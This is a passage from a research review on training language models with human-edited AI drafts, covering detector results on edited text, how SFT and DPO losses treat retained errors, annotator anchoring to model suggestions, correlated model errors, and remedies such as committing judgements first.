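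| Detector | Human vs. draft | Human vs. edited | Edited vs. draft | Share of gap left after editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 84% | 61% | 77% | 0.29 |
| MAGE | 74% | 64% | 61% | 0.57 |
| Log probability | 88% | 78% | 69% | 0.66 |
| Entropy, reversed | 90% | 82% | 68% | 0.73 |
| OpenAI RoBERTa-base | 67% | 49% | 67% | about 0 |

The last column is a new calculation. Suppose a detector's scores for each group of texts follow a bell curve, with the same spread for every group. Then

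AUROC = Φ(d / √2),

where d is the distance between the averages of two groups in standard deviations, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For Binoculars, 84% between human answers and drafts corresponds to a d of 1.40, and 61% between human answers and edited texts corresponds to 0.40. Dividing 0.40 by 1.40 gives 0.29, so editing closed about 70% of the gap. This is the one-draft anchoring index again, with the detector's score as the property of the text.

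With Qwen2-7B, the entropy detector scored 10% on human answers against drafts, which means it ranked 90% of pairs the wrong way round. Reversing its output makes it as informative as a detector that ranks 90% correctly, although Artemova and colleagues describe it as no better than guessing because its scores are far below 50%. Reversed, it separates human answers from edited texts better than any other configuration in the study. Picking the best of 33 configurations after seeing the results makes performance look better than it is, and these detectors would probably do somewhat worse on new texts.

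The detectors disagree because they rely on different features. An editor who removes a chatty opening and a few stock phrases may remove most of what a trained classifier such as OpenAI's relies on. Other detectors measure the predictability of the whole text, which depends on every sentence the editor keeps or rewrites around the same content. The style embeddings used by Baumler and colleagues are closer to this second kind of measure. They also compare edited texts with the writing of a particular model and a particular person, whereas a detector only scores how human a text looks. An edited text can therefore look human without resembling its editor's own writing. When Baumler and colleagues used a detector, its scores also moved toward human.

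Beemo's editors were experienced in revising model output and followed guidelines to remove signs of an AI assistant, and lead editors checked every submission. The people editing vows and apologies were trying to sound like themselves and had to spend only two minutes on each draft.

The amount of editing by the experts made little difference to most detectors, which did about equally well on texts with 20% to 40% changed and texts with 60% to 80% changed. Artemova and colleagues also had GPT-4o edit the drafts. It changed about 60% of the text, not much less than the experts, but Binoculars distinguished its versions from human answers 78% of the time, compared with 61% for the experts' versions. The log probability detector showed a much smaller difference (81% for GPT-4o's versions and 78% for the experts'). In data like Meta's, where an annotator may let a model rewrite its own answer,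 the rewritten text will therefore contain more of the model's traces, by at least one measure, than a text edited by a person.

Beemo can't show that everything the detectors still find in edited texts comes from the drafts. The edited texts are longer than the human answers and come from different people, so some of the remaining gap may be a difference between the two groups. The tests also left out commercial detectors, which might perform better.

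### What the datasets don't record

None of these datasets includes the answer the same editor would have written without the draft. Beemo's human answers come from No Robots, and LAMP's come from published writers. LAMP's human paragraphs are also a poor baseline because GPT-4o wrote each instruction from the paragraph itself. Collecting the missing answers for a whole dataset would cost more than editing saves, but a sample would be enough. A developer could randomly pick a few hundred prompts, have some editors answer them from scratch, and have others edit the drafts.

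HelpSteer3 comes close to the two-draft design, because Wang and colleagues collected two responses to each prompt, usually from different models. Where both responses passed the filter and went to editors, researchers could calculate the anchoring index, though it would partly reflect the rule against unrequested changes. For 50 paragraphs in LAMP, three editors revised the same draft. These edits show how much editors differ, but not how strongly the draft influences them.

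The datasets also don't record why an editor kept a sentence. LAMP's software logged every edit in order, and HelpSteer3's editors wrote a summary of their changes, but neither record covers the sentences that nobody changed. A sentence that an editor checked and approved looks the same as one she skimmed past. In a small sample, developers could tell these apart by asking editors to mark each sentence they had checked and to say whether they would have included it themselves.

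## What a model learns from the text an editor leaves in place

A sentence the editor leaves in place has the same effect on a model in training whether she checked it or skimmed past it. The loss determines the strength and even the direction of that effect.

Suppose a user asks for a short account of the Panama Canal. A model drafts 100 words and gives 1913 as the year the canal opened, when the right year is 1914. The editor replaces 15 words, the first of which is the 41st word of the answer. She overlooks the year, which is the 60th. (The example treats each word as one token.)

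### Fine-tuning on the edited answer

In supervised fine-tuning, the loss for this example is

loss = −[log p(w₁) + log p(w₂) + … + log p(w₁₀₀)] / 100,

where p(w₆₀), for instance, is the probability that the model gives to the 60th word after the prompt and the first 59 words of the edited answer. Nothing in the formula depends on who wrote a word. The model's own words make up 85 of the 100 targets, and "1913" is one of them.

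The lower the probability a model gives a target word, the more a training step on that word changes the model. The model computes a score for every possible next word and converts the scores into probabilities. A training step raises the target's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the target's probability, and lowers every other word's score in proportion to that word's own probability. If the target is 1913, and the model gives it a probability of 0.60 and 1914 a probability of 0.35, the push on 1913 is +0.40 and the push on 1914 is −0.35. Most retained words get hardly any push, because the model wrote them and already gives them a high probability. The editor's 15 words usually have lower probabilities, so each has more effect than a typical retained word. Retained words with low probabilities also get a strong push, and a wrong year may well be among them.

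Each missed error makes the model more likely to repeat it, but the effect of the whole dataset depends on how often the error appears there compared with how often the model makes it. Suppose that over many similar questions the model gives the wrong year 60% of the time, and that editors miss two thirds of wrong years, as Biro's physicians did with errors in drafted replies. Then 40% of the edited answers contain a wrong year, and the error rate of a model that learns to match them falls from 60% to 40%.

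That calculation assumes that each answer appears in the drafts as often as the model's probabilities imply. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues generated drafts at temperature 0, always taking the most likely next word. If the developer of the canal model does the same, every draft has the wrong year, and so do 67% of the edited answers. The trained model then gives the wrong year more often than it did before training, even though editors corrected a third of the drafts.

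### What cancels in a preference pair

A common way to train on preference pairs is direct preference optimisation (DPO). For a pair in which the edited answer E beats the draft D, the loss is

loss = −log σ(βm), with m = [log p(E) − log p₀(E)] − [log p(D) − log p₀(D)].

Here p is the model in training, p₀ is a frozen copy from before training, β controls the strength of the preference, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The margin m is how much more log-probability E has gained than D since training began. It starts at 0, where the loss is log 2 (about 0.69), and the loss falls as m grows.

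The log-probability of an answer is a sum with one term per word, each depending on the prompt and all the words before it:

log p(E) = log p(e₁) + log p(e₂ | e₁) + … + log p(e₁₀₀ | e₁ … e₉₉).

The draft has a sum of the same form. The first 40 words, and the text before each of them, are identical in both answers, so the first 40 terms are equal and cancel in the subtraction. Their gradients, which determine how training changes the model, cancel too. *TAB-PO* (Fodeh, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives this derivation, which shows that everything before the first difference cancels exactly.

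After the first difference, 15 words differ and 45 are the same, but each shared word now follows a slightly different text. The term for the wrong year is

log p(1913 | first 59 words of E) − log p(1913 | first 59 words of D).

An unchanged word's gradients in the draft and the edited version nearly cancel if the edits before it hardly affect what the model expects next, but they need not cancel exactly. Three quarters of the terms that remain belong to unchanged words. Fodeh and colleagues call the resulting waste gradient dilution. They study models that extract information into a fixed format, where two outputs can share nearly all their brackets and field names and differ in a single label. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the point to common words in general, since words with equal weight in the loss can still have different gradients,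 depending on the text before them.

If the wrong year had been the 20th word, its contribution would have cancelled exactly, so training on the pair would not have directly raised or lowered its probability. The probability the model gives 1913 could still shift a little, because all words share the same parameters and training on one can change the probabilities of others.

### Which year the training rewards

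The table shows the probabilities of 1913 and 1914 across four training examples. The model gives 1913 a probability of 0.60 and 1914 a probability of 0.35 after the edited text, and 0.55 and 0.40 after the draft's slightly different text. The fourth row pairs the edited answer with another model's answer, which has the right year, and the probabilities are again 0.60 and 0.35. For simplicity, we assume that pushes from different contexts act on the same scores.

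| Training example | Push on 1913 | Push on 1914 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the edited answer | +0.40 | −0.35 |
| Edited answer over draft, year missed | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| Edited answer over draft, year corrected | −1.05 | +1.05 |
| Edited answer over another answer with 1914 | +1.00 | −1.00 |

The last three rows are the winning answer's pushes minus the losing answer's. In the second row, for example, the push on 1913 is 0.40 − 0.45 = −0.05. DPO multiplies all three rows by the same factor, β/2 at the start of training, so they can be compared with one another but not directly with the first row.

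If the editor misses the year, the model learns almost nothing about it from the pair of edited answer and draft, and the small effect could as easily have gone the other way. If she corrects the year, the model learns the correction strongly. The fourth row shows the harmful case. The edited answer may have been preferred because it is clearer and better organised, but the pair has only one label for the whole answer, so training rewards 1913 and penalises 1914 about as strongly as a deliberate correction would reward 1914 and penalise 1913.

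Meta's ranking for Llama 3, with the edited answer first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last, produces pairs of both kinds. Suppose the annotator chose the draft with 1913 over a rambling answer with 1914, then edited the draft and missed the year. The ranking implies three pairs:

- edited over chosen, which is nearly neutral about the year;
- chosen over rejected, which rewards 1913;
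- edited over rejected, which rewards 1913 again.

Meta used these rankings to train a reward model, which scores answers, and used the scores to choose sampled answers for fine-tuning. Editing adds a second comparison that favours the wrong year, although the annotator did not judge the year in either comparison.

The damage depends on how often the better answer is also the more accurate one. In *Mask-DPO*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured something close to this without human editors. They sampled several answers to each question from Llama 3.1 8B, had a program label every sentence as correct or incorrect, and paired the answer with the highest share of correct sentences with the one with the lowest. They trained one version with plain DPO and another with a loss that left out the incorrect sentences in winning answers and the correct sentences in losing ones. Those sentences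 correspond to 1913 and 1914 in the fourth row.

The share of correct sentences on new questions was 49.2% before training, 68.4% with plain DPO and 77.5% with the masked version. Plain DPO still improved accuracy because the winning answers had more correct sentences on the whole, but the misdirected rewards and penalties lowered its score by about nine points. The gap was smaller with a second scoring program that was not used to build the pairs, at 23.4% for plain DPO and 25.6% for the masked version. Edited responses may improve accuracy less than the pairs in the experiment did, since Gu and colleagues chose their winning answers for accuracy and annotators choose theirs for many reasons.

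Developers could apply the same remedy to revision-based data. If editors marked the sentences they had checked, a developer could drop the unchecked ones from the loss in both fine-tuning and preference training.

### Pairs that are too similar

An edited answer and its draft are unusually alike for a preference pair, and this can destabilise DPO. The margin is the difference between the changes in the two answers' log-probabilities, so it can grow while both answers become less likely. If the log-probability of the edited answer falls by 3 and that of the draft falls by 5, the margin rises by 2 and the loss improves. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this likelihood displacement. It is harmless if the lost probability goes to answers that are just as good. But in experiments with one-word answers, when the preferred and rejected words were similar in meaning, the words that gained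 the most probability were often opposite in meaning to the preferred one.

Developers counter this by adding a term that keeps the chosen answer likely. For Llama 3, Meta added a supervised loss on the chosen answer with a weight of 0.2. It also left formatting tokens out of the DPO loss, after finding that including them could make the model repeat itself at the end of an answer or stop abruptly. Meta attributed this to the loss pushing a token's probability up and down at once when the token appears in both answers.

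The supervised term has a drawback for edited answers because it makes every retained word a target again. It pushes 1913 up even in the pair where the pushes on that word had nearly cancelled. The method of Fodeh and colleagues has the same weakness in a more concentrated form. It pushes up words in the winning output when the model's confidence in them is below a threshold, which was 0.87 in their main experiments, so 1913 at 0.60 would qualify. This worked well for them, and lowering the threshold to 0.25 cut the model's scores on one dataset by about 18 points. But their winning outputs were reference answers assumed to be correct. In an edited response, a word the model was unsure of may be an error the editor missed.

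### A model that learned to copy

HelpSteer3 shows a more visible effect of retained text. Wang and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model to produce a human editor's version of a draft from the prompt, the draft and people's comments on it. The human editors had never returned a draft unchanged, but after supervised fine-tuning the model did so for about 30% of drafts, even when the comments named clear faults.

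Wang and colleagues suspect that models can take a shortcut by copying the draft, because the loss counts every token and human edits preserve most of them. In the canal example, a model that copies the draft perfectly gets 85 of the 100 words right without having learned anything about editing.

Their way of generating text could also have contributed, because they had the model take the most likely word at every step. Suppose the model has correctly learned that an editor changes about 15% of a draft, but it can't predict where. Copying then has a probability of about 85% at each word, so the model always copies and outputs the whole draft unchanged.

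To stop the copying, the researchers trained a reward model on pairs in which a good edit was the preferred response. Half the pairs compared it with an edit that ignored the comments, and half with the unchanged draft. Reinforcement learning against this reward model eliminated the copying. However, the whole system's score rose only from 86.4 to 87.0 on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, and fell from 64.4 to 62.8 on the easier AlpacaEval.

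A model trained to answer questions can't copy a draft word for word, because it is never given one. The closest equivalent is to keep writing much as it did before training, which is harder to notice.

### Learning from the difference between draft and revision

In the canal example, training on the edited answer paired with the draft acts mostly on the editor's changes, while fine-tuning trains on the whole edited answer. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that is consistent with this. People marked the passages they liked or disliked in 277 answers by Llama 3.1 8B and gave their reasons. Llama, rather than the people, then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, 1,303 in all. The researchers trained the same model on different combinations of the results, and four people compared the trained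 models' answers to 40 new prompts. The table gives the models' Elo ratings, which summarise their wins and losses against each other.

| Training data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 1383 |
| Fully revised answers, by supervised fine-tuning | 1377 |
| Pairs of two answers that people had compared | 1465 |
| Pairs of the original and a version with one passage rewritten | 1525 |
| Pairs of the original and the fully revised answer | 1612 |
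| Pairs from every step of the revision | 1634 |

Fine-tuning on the revised answers alone made no difference, but the same answers produced large gains when paired with the originals. The gap between ratings of 1465 and 1634 corresponds to winning about 73% of the time, but it is barely statistically significant with the human judges. An automatic judge found a larger gap. People took 9% longer to mark passages than to choose the better answer.

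A simpler possible explanation for the failure of fine-tuning is that 277 examples are too few. A larger experiment by Wang and colleagues supports this. They had NVIDIA's Nemotron model draft answers to about 22,000 prompts, ran the drafts through their trained commenting and editing models, and fine-tuned Nemotron on the best results. Its Arena Hard score rose from 85.0 to 88.4. Some of that gain must come from selection, since a reward model picked the best of several revised answers to each prompt.

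CH-Wang and colleagues also had trouble training on revision pairs. Plain DPO on the step-by-step pairs could break the model completely, and they got their best results with a variant of DPO designed for near-identical answers. The experiment is evidence that revision pairs work well in training, but it can't show how anchoring by human editors affects them, because a model wrote all the revisions. People marked the passages to fix, and anything they left unmarked stayed in unless Llama changed it while fixing something else.

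Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, trained reward models for writing quality on 1,000 pairs from the LAMP corpus, each containing a draft paragraph and a professional writer's edit of it. The models learned to rank the edit above the draft and to predict a quality score from 1 to 10 for each. On a benchmark of 4,729 pairwise judgements of writing quality, the best model agreed with the human verdict 74.3% of the time, compared with 64.3% for OpenAI's o3. GPT-4o agreed 40.9% of the time, worse than guessing, because it tended to choose machine-written text over human writing.

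The overall score covers a wide range of results. The reward model was right 99.8% of the time on one set of human and machine texts, 72.6% on LAMP's own test pairs, and 67.3% on pairs in which people wrote both texts. A commercial AI detector, which does not assess quality, scored 100% on the first set, so the reward model probably learned from the edits partly how to recognise machine writing. But it beat the detector by 16 points on LAMP and by 20 on the human pairs, so it must have learned something about quality too.

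The researchers also found that a reward model trained only on LAMP couldn't fully reward better human writing. They added 180 paragraphs that people had written from scratch, 100 by award-winning authors and 80 by students in creative writing programmes, and retrained it. Edited drafts teach a model which of two versions is better, but if even the best version started from a draft, the data contain no example of what a good writer would have written without one.

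### Edited drafts against answers written from scratch

The most direct test would be to train one copy of a model on edited responses and another on answers that people wrote from scratch to the same prompts. Such experiments are rare. *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2023) comes closest, using small Python programming tasks. For each task that a 6-billion-parameter model had failed, an annotator picked a faulty program that looked easy to fix and made the fewest edits needed for it to pass the task's tests. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on these repairs for 78 tasks and another on the dataset's human-written solutions to the same tasks.

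Training on the repairs raised the share of the model's programs for new tasks that passed all tests from 26% to 33%, while training on the human-written solutions lowered it to 22%. The test set had only 100 tasks, so these figures are uncertain. The repairs probably worked better because they were closer to the model's own style, whereas some human-written solutions were very unlike anything it would have produced.

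*I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, by Ren, Wu and Liu (2024), tests this explanation on reasoning problems. Mistral 7B and Llama 2 13B first answered 1,000 questions from a dataset, and GPT-4 corrected their answers with as few changes as possible. The comparison models trained on the datasets' human-written answers. The table gives accuracy on new questions, with the programming experiment in the first row.

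| Model and task | Editor | Untrained | Trained on human-written answers | Trained on edited drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen, Python tasks | People | 26% | 22% | 33% |
| Mistral, school mathematics | GPT-4 | 41% | 43% | 56% |
| Mistral, algebra | GPT-4 | 19% | 21% | 31% |
| Mistral, common-sense questions | GPT-4 | 50% | 68% | 70% |
| Llama 2, school mathematics | GPT-4 | 35% | 36% | 43% |
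| Llama 2, algebra | GPT-4 | 13% | 13% | 17% |
| Llama 2, common-sense questions | GPT-4 | 60% | 63% | 65% |

Edited drafts did better in every row, though only slightly on the common-sense questions. Ren and colleagues attribute this to familiar wording. To test this, they had GPT-4 rephrase its own answers and sorted the versions by how predictable they were to the model in training. Mistral reached 30% on algebra after training on the more predictable versions and 23% after training on the less predictable ones, although the content was the same. The text an editor leaves in place may therefore help training, because the model has less unfamiliar wording to learn along with the correction.

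Three things limit how far this applies to anchored human editors. GPT-4 was much stronger than the two models it corrected, so its edits also added knowledge, although training on its own complete answers worked only about as well as training on its minimal corrections. The programming study discarded every repair that failed a test, and few kinds of answer have such a test. GPT-4's corrections did contain some errors, though, and training on them still worked. Finally, both experiments measured only whether answers were correct, so a model could score well while opening every reply with the same sentence of sympathy.

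Nobody seems to have published the equivalent experiment in machine translation, although the field has produced both kinds of text for years. *Beyond Human-Only* (2024) comes close, but it measured the quality of data collected in different ways and did not train a system on that data. It found that editing greatly reduced the quality differences between good and poor starting translations but did not remove them. Cohere's translation model (*North Small Translate*, 2026) was trained on post-edited translations, but a stronger language model did the editing because human post-edits are scarce and hard to scale. Its developers kept an edited translation only when it scored higher than the draft on an automatic metric, which mostly excluded translations that were already good enough to need little editing.

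The missing experiment would be simple. Translators would translate the same texts from scratch and by editing drafts, with texts assigned at random, and researchers would train identical systems on the two sets. They would need to compare the lexical variety of the systems' output as well as its accuracy, because Toral found less variety in edited translations than in those written from scratch.

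## How independent the judgements of editors are

One editor may keep a sentence she barely read, so a developer who wants more assurance can have five people edit the same draft. If all five keep the sentence, their agreement is weaker evidence than five independent judgements would be, because all five saw it in the same draft before deciding.

### What five editors are worth

The anchoring weight gives a rough idea of how much that matters. Take a measurable property, such as length, and suppose that across many prompts the drafts' values and the editors' from-scratch values vary equally (a variance of 1) and have nothing to do with each other. Each final value is λ times the draft's value plus (1 − λ) times the editor's own. Multiplying a quantity by a weight multiplies its variance by the square of that weight, so the final values have a variance of λ² + (1 − λ)². Two editors of one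 draft share the whole draft term, and they share their own terms only as far as they would have agreed anyway. If r is the correlation between two people writing from scratch, then

correlation between two editors = (λ² + (1 − λ)²r) / (λ² + (1 − λ)²).

With λ = 0.6 and r = 0.1, this is 0.376 / 0.52, or about 0.72.

A correlation converts into an effective number of judgements, which is how many fully independent ones would have an equally stable average:

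effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation).

Five people writing from scratch are equivalent to 5 / 1.4, or about 3.6, independent judgements, while five editors of the same draft are equivalent to only 5 / 3.89, or about 1.3. Hiring more editors for that draft hardly helps, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1 / 0.72, or about 1.4. Two people writing from scratch already provide about 1.8.

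These figures are an illustration, and they change with the assumptions. If one model's drafts vary only half as much as people's answers do, the correlation falls to 0.58 and the five editors are worth 1.5. A bigger change comes from how editors use the draft. The formula assumes that each editor blends the draft's value with her own, which is plausible for length. A year or a recommendation is different, because she either keeps it or replaces it. If each editor independently keeps the draft's version 60% of the time, the correlation is λ² + (1 − λ)²r, or 0.38, and the five are worth 2.0. (On this version, the rise in physicians' agreement from 0.10 to 0.52 would fit a λ of about 0.7.)

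The least realistic assumption is that a draft has nothing in common with what people would write. A good draft resembles a good answer, so editors may agree more partly because their answers are more accurate. Suppose each prompt has a right value, and two people writing from scratch agree a little only because both lean towards it. If their answers have a correlation of r = 0.1 with each other, each person's answers have a correlation of 0.32 with the right values. The table compares people writing from scratch with editors of a worthless draft, which has no correlation with the right values, and editors of a good draft, which has a correlation of 0.8. Both groups of editors blend, with λ = 0.6.

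| | Correlation between two people | Accuracy of one | Accuracy of five, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing from scratch | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Editing a worthless draft | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Editing a good draft | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.84 |

One edit of the good draft correlates better with the right values than the average of five answers from scratch, so anchoring to a good draft can give better results for less work. But editors of the worthless draft agree with each other nearly as much as editors of the good one, so a developer who looks only at agreement could not tell the two cases apart.

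*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) raises the same concern about people who check machine-suggested labels. Studies often judge such labels by how well the checkers agree, which overstates quality when they all saw the same suggestion. The paper also cites earlier work finding that errors are more systematic when people start from a machine's labels and more random when they work alone. Averaging over several people reduces random errors but not systematic ones.

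### Labels that a model suggested

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured the effect with labels, which are easier to compare than texts. Annotators chose which of 20 themes, such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of family, were mentioned in each of 200 quotes from community conversations in New York about vaccines and the pandemic. Five people labelled every quote without help. Other groups of five labelled the same quotes with suggestions from GPT-4, shown as a plain list, as a list marked as coming from AI, or as answers already highlighted on the screen. The preregistered experiment had 410 annotators, including those in repeats with a second model and with conversations from Boston.

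The table gives the share of GPT-4's labels that the annotators also chose. The ranges cover the three ways of showing the suggestions.

| Annotators who chose the label | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

An unaided majority rejected 60% of GPT-4's labels. If the aided majorities kept every label that an unaided majority would have chosen, they also accepted between 68% and 78% of the labels that an unaided majority would have rejected. Unanimous agreement was most common when the answers were already highlighted. Unaided majorities found the theme "basing decisions on data" in four quotes, while majorities who saw the plain list found it in 19, so someone studying why New Yorkers got vaccinated would have drawn a different conclusion from each set of labels.

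The suggestions didn't save time. Annotators spent 54 seconds per quote without them and 66 to 79 seconds with them, though they spent some of the extra time answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were. With suggestions, they also felt more confident and believed they understood the task better. They failed simple comprehension checks about as often with suggestions as without, so carelessness is probably not the main explanation.

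Schroeder and colleagues then scored the models against the human labels using F1, which combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that it found, and has a maximum of 1. The models were the same in each comparison, but GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided majority and 0.79 against people who had seen its suggestions. Llama 3.1 scored 0.44 against the unaided majority and 0.79 against people who had seen Llama's suggestions.

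The arithmetic behind this is simple. Suppose a model agrees with unaided people on 60 quotes out of 100. People who review its labels accept those 60, and also give way on half of the other 40. The model's measured accuracy is now 80%. In general, if a is the model's agreement with unaided people and h is the share of disagreements in which reviewers give way, its measured accuracy is

a + (1 − a)h.

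A weak model gains more than a strong one because editors would disagree with it more often, which leaves more disagreements that anchoring can turn into agreement. With h at one half, a model that starts at 90% gains 5 points and one that starts at 60% gains 20. The experiment shows a similar pattern across themes. GPT-4's score stayed at 0.81 on life after the pandemic, where it had been best, and rose from 0.28 to 0.82 on trust in community organisations.

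Some of the gain may come from better labels. With 20 themes to consider, unaided annotators must have overlooked some, and their agreement with one another was only low to moderate. Suggestions could have reminded annotators of themes that were really in the quotes. Measuring how much of the rise is improvement would take a better standard than either set of labels, such as labels from experts who know the communities. Schroeder and colleagues also expect that specialists might follow suggestions less than crowdworkers do.

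Even if the suggestions improved the labels, they would still distort comparisons between models. A test set that people made by reviewing GPT-4's labels favours GPT-4 over Llama wherever both answers are defensible. A reference answer that someone edited from one model's draft also favours that model if the test rewards similarity to the reference.

### Asking for a judgement first

One remedy is to have people commit to their own ideas before they see the draft. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Timing Matters*, tested this with 60 people who had to think of arguments for a health claim, such as that urine doesn't help a jellyfish sting. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, while the other half had to write at least three ideas of their own first.

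The group that started alone had ideas less similar to GPT-4's (0.65 against 0.90 on a measure of shared words). This is partly due to the design, since they came up with three of their ideas before GPT-4 suggested any. They also had more ideas, an average of 5.6 against 3.9, though that difference could be chance (p = 0.063), and took 711 seconds instead of 575. Qin and colleagues didn't test whether the ideas were better, and they told participants not to worry about facts.

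The result is probably better evidence about the first judgement than about later editing. The British adults in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues also wrote their own opinions first, and they still left most of the AI's paragraphs unchanged. Writing first doesn't stop people from accepting a draft afterwards, but it leaves a record of what they thought before they saw it, which a developer should keep along with the final text.

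Writing a whole answer before seeing the model's draft would take more time than editing saves, but a shorter commitment might be enough to keep an editor's judgement independent. Before the draft appears, a physician could record whether the patient needs a visit, or an editor could note the main points and a rough length. If the final text departs from these notes, somebody can ask why. This would probably take little time, but nobody seems to have tested it on full drafts.

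Some annotation projects already work in this order. For *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a dataset by Gao, Monroe and colleagues at Duolingo, language experts labelled sentences by what they reveal about the speaker before anyone considered a model's judgements. Gao and colleagues then used disagreements between the experts and the models to choose which labels a senior expert should check, citing Schroeder and colleagues among their reasons. They didn't compare this order with the reverse.

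### Giving editors different drafts

Another option is to give each editor a different draft. If d is the correlation between two drafts for the same prompt, the first term of the numerator in the blending formula becomes λ²d. With λ and r as before, a d of 0.5 lowers the correlation between editors from 0.72 to 0.38, and five editors count as 2.0 independent judgements instead of 1.3. If the drafts are unrelated (d = 0), the correlation falls to 0.03 and five editors count as 4.5 independent judgements, which is more than five people writing from scratch would provide.

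That last figure is misleading as a measure of what people think. The extra variety comes from the drafts, and each editor still supplies only 40% of the final value. Using different drafts stops one draft's error from appearing in all five answers, but it doesn't add any human judgement.

In an experiment by Doshi and Hauser, people who could see plot ideas from GPT-4 wrote short stories that were more alike than those of people who wrote alone. All the ideas had come from one prompt. Wan and Kalman (2025), in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, later tested varied suggestions by having GPT-4o write 300 plots as ten invented people. Plots by different personas had a similarity of 82.9 out of 100, compared with 91.0 for plots from Doshi and Hauser's single prompt.

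People then wrote eight-sentence stories, with access to no plots, one plot or up to five. The average similarity of a story to the rest of its group was 90.6 without plots, 90.1 with one and 90.2 with up to five, and the differences were not statistically significant. In the earlier experiment, similarity had risen by 0.9 points with one idea and 0.7 with five. This is encouraging, but Wan and Kalman analysed only 97 stories and estimated that they had a 55% chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed. Their writers also saw only three-sentence plots, whereas a full draft leaves a writer much less to decide. Variety can also make errors harder to spot, since students in Scourneau and De Faria Pires's experiment missed more of the errors in the more varied French draft.

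Drafts from a second model take editors no extra time, and they prevent the most direct form of the evaluation problem, grading a model against its own suggestions. How much independence they add depends on how different the models are. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, when guessing would give 33%. On another, they did so 42% of the time, when guessing would give 13%. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

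In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. An editor who sees the same error in drafts from two such models may take their agreement as confirmation that it is correct.

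Models can also give similar answers to subjective questions. In *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?*, Stolwijk, Boukes and Trilling (2025) had 20 combinations of model and prompt judge whether replies to YouTube videos were rational. All 20 matched the human coders on about a fifth of the replies. On the rest, they agreed with one another more than with the people. In the New York data, too, Llama's labels were closer to GPT-4's (an F1 of 0.62) than to the unaided majority's (0.44). A second model therefore helps, but its judgements are far from independent of the first's. Nobody seems to have measured whether people anchor less to another model's draft, and there is no obvious reason they would.

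### Making editors look harder

The remaining measures leave one draft in place and try to get people to question it. One is to have software mark the passages most likely to be wrong. *QE4PE* tested this with 24 professional translators, who edited Italian or Dutch machine translations of medical abstracts and social media posts. They worked with no marks, marks from one of two automatic methods, or marks on passages that other professionals had changed. The researchers had planted 13 serious errors, such as reversed statements and altered numbers.

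Translators who saw marks corrected 16% to 20% more of the planted errors. The marks didn't reliably make them faster. With marks, two thirds were up to twice as slow on the medical texts, and two thirds were up to three times as fast on the social media posts. Translators into Italian edited more than twice as much with marks as without, but translators into Dutch edited about a third less and concentrated on the marked passages. Most of the translators said the marks had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, although the results for the planted errors suggest that they had.

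Marking possible errors in a draft does little to make editors' judgements more independent if every editor sees the same marks. Like the draft, the marks influence every editor, and an editor may assume an unmarked passage is fine. This is a particular risk for style, since software that looks for errors won't mark a stock phrase.

Asking for reasons had a larger effect in an experiment with students. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, had students in a data science course write a short research proposal, then showed them eight suggestions from GPT-4.1 for improving it. Four were deliberately bad. One recommended an invented theory with made-up references. Some students only accepted or rejected each suggestion, while others also had to write a reason for each decision. The students who gave reasons accepted 41% of the bad suggestions, compared with 65% for those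 who didn't. The two groups accepted sound suggestions at similar rates (86% with reasons, 81% without).

Excluding students who accepted all eight suggestions, the median student took 297 seconds when required to give reasons and 121 seconds when not. Many of the reasons were empty, such as "worth adding" or "it's reasonable", so the requirement may have worked mostly by slowing students down. Students who had to give reasons still accepted two in five of the bad suggestions.

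Beck and colleagues tested whether extra work can also make people less likely to catch errors. Their 2,784 participants checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports, and half had to type in the right figure whenever they called one wrong. That half flagged fewer figures and missed more errors, but they also rejected fewer correct figures, so overall accuracy barely differed (68% with the requirement and 66% without). Only disagreeing took extra work in this task. Tao and colleagues instead asked students for a reason whether they accepted or rejected a suggestion, so accepting was no longer the easier option. Editing has the same imbalance as Beck's task, since an editor can leave a sentence alone without doing any extra work. A form that asks editors to explain only their changes makes the imbalance worse. It would be better to also ask about a few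 of the sentences they kept.

In Beck's experiment, a bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference, although it was only 75 pence. Participants' views of AI mattered more, as those with a less favourable view missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall.

### Planted errors

Planted errors can serve as a warning or as a measurement, but the evidence that they work as a warning is poor. Half of Beck's participants saw three wrong figures at the start of the task, and the other half saw three correct ones. Over the next seven figures, the two groups were about equally accurate and missed errors about equally often. The three wrong figures apparently did not make people more suspicious, though they might work better if someone pointed them out.

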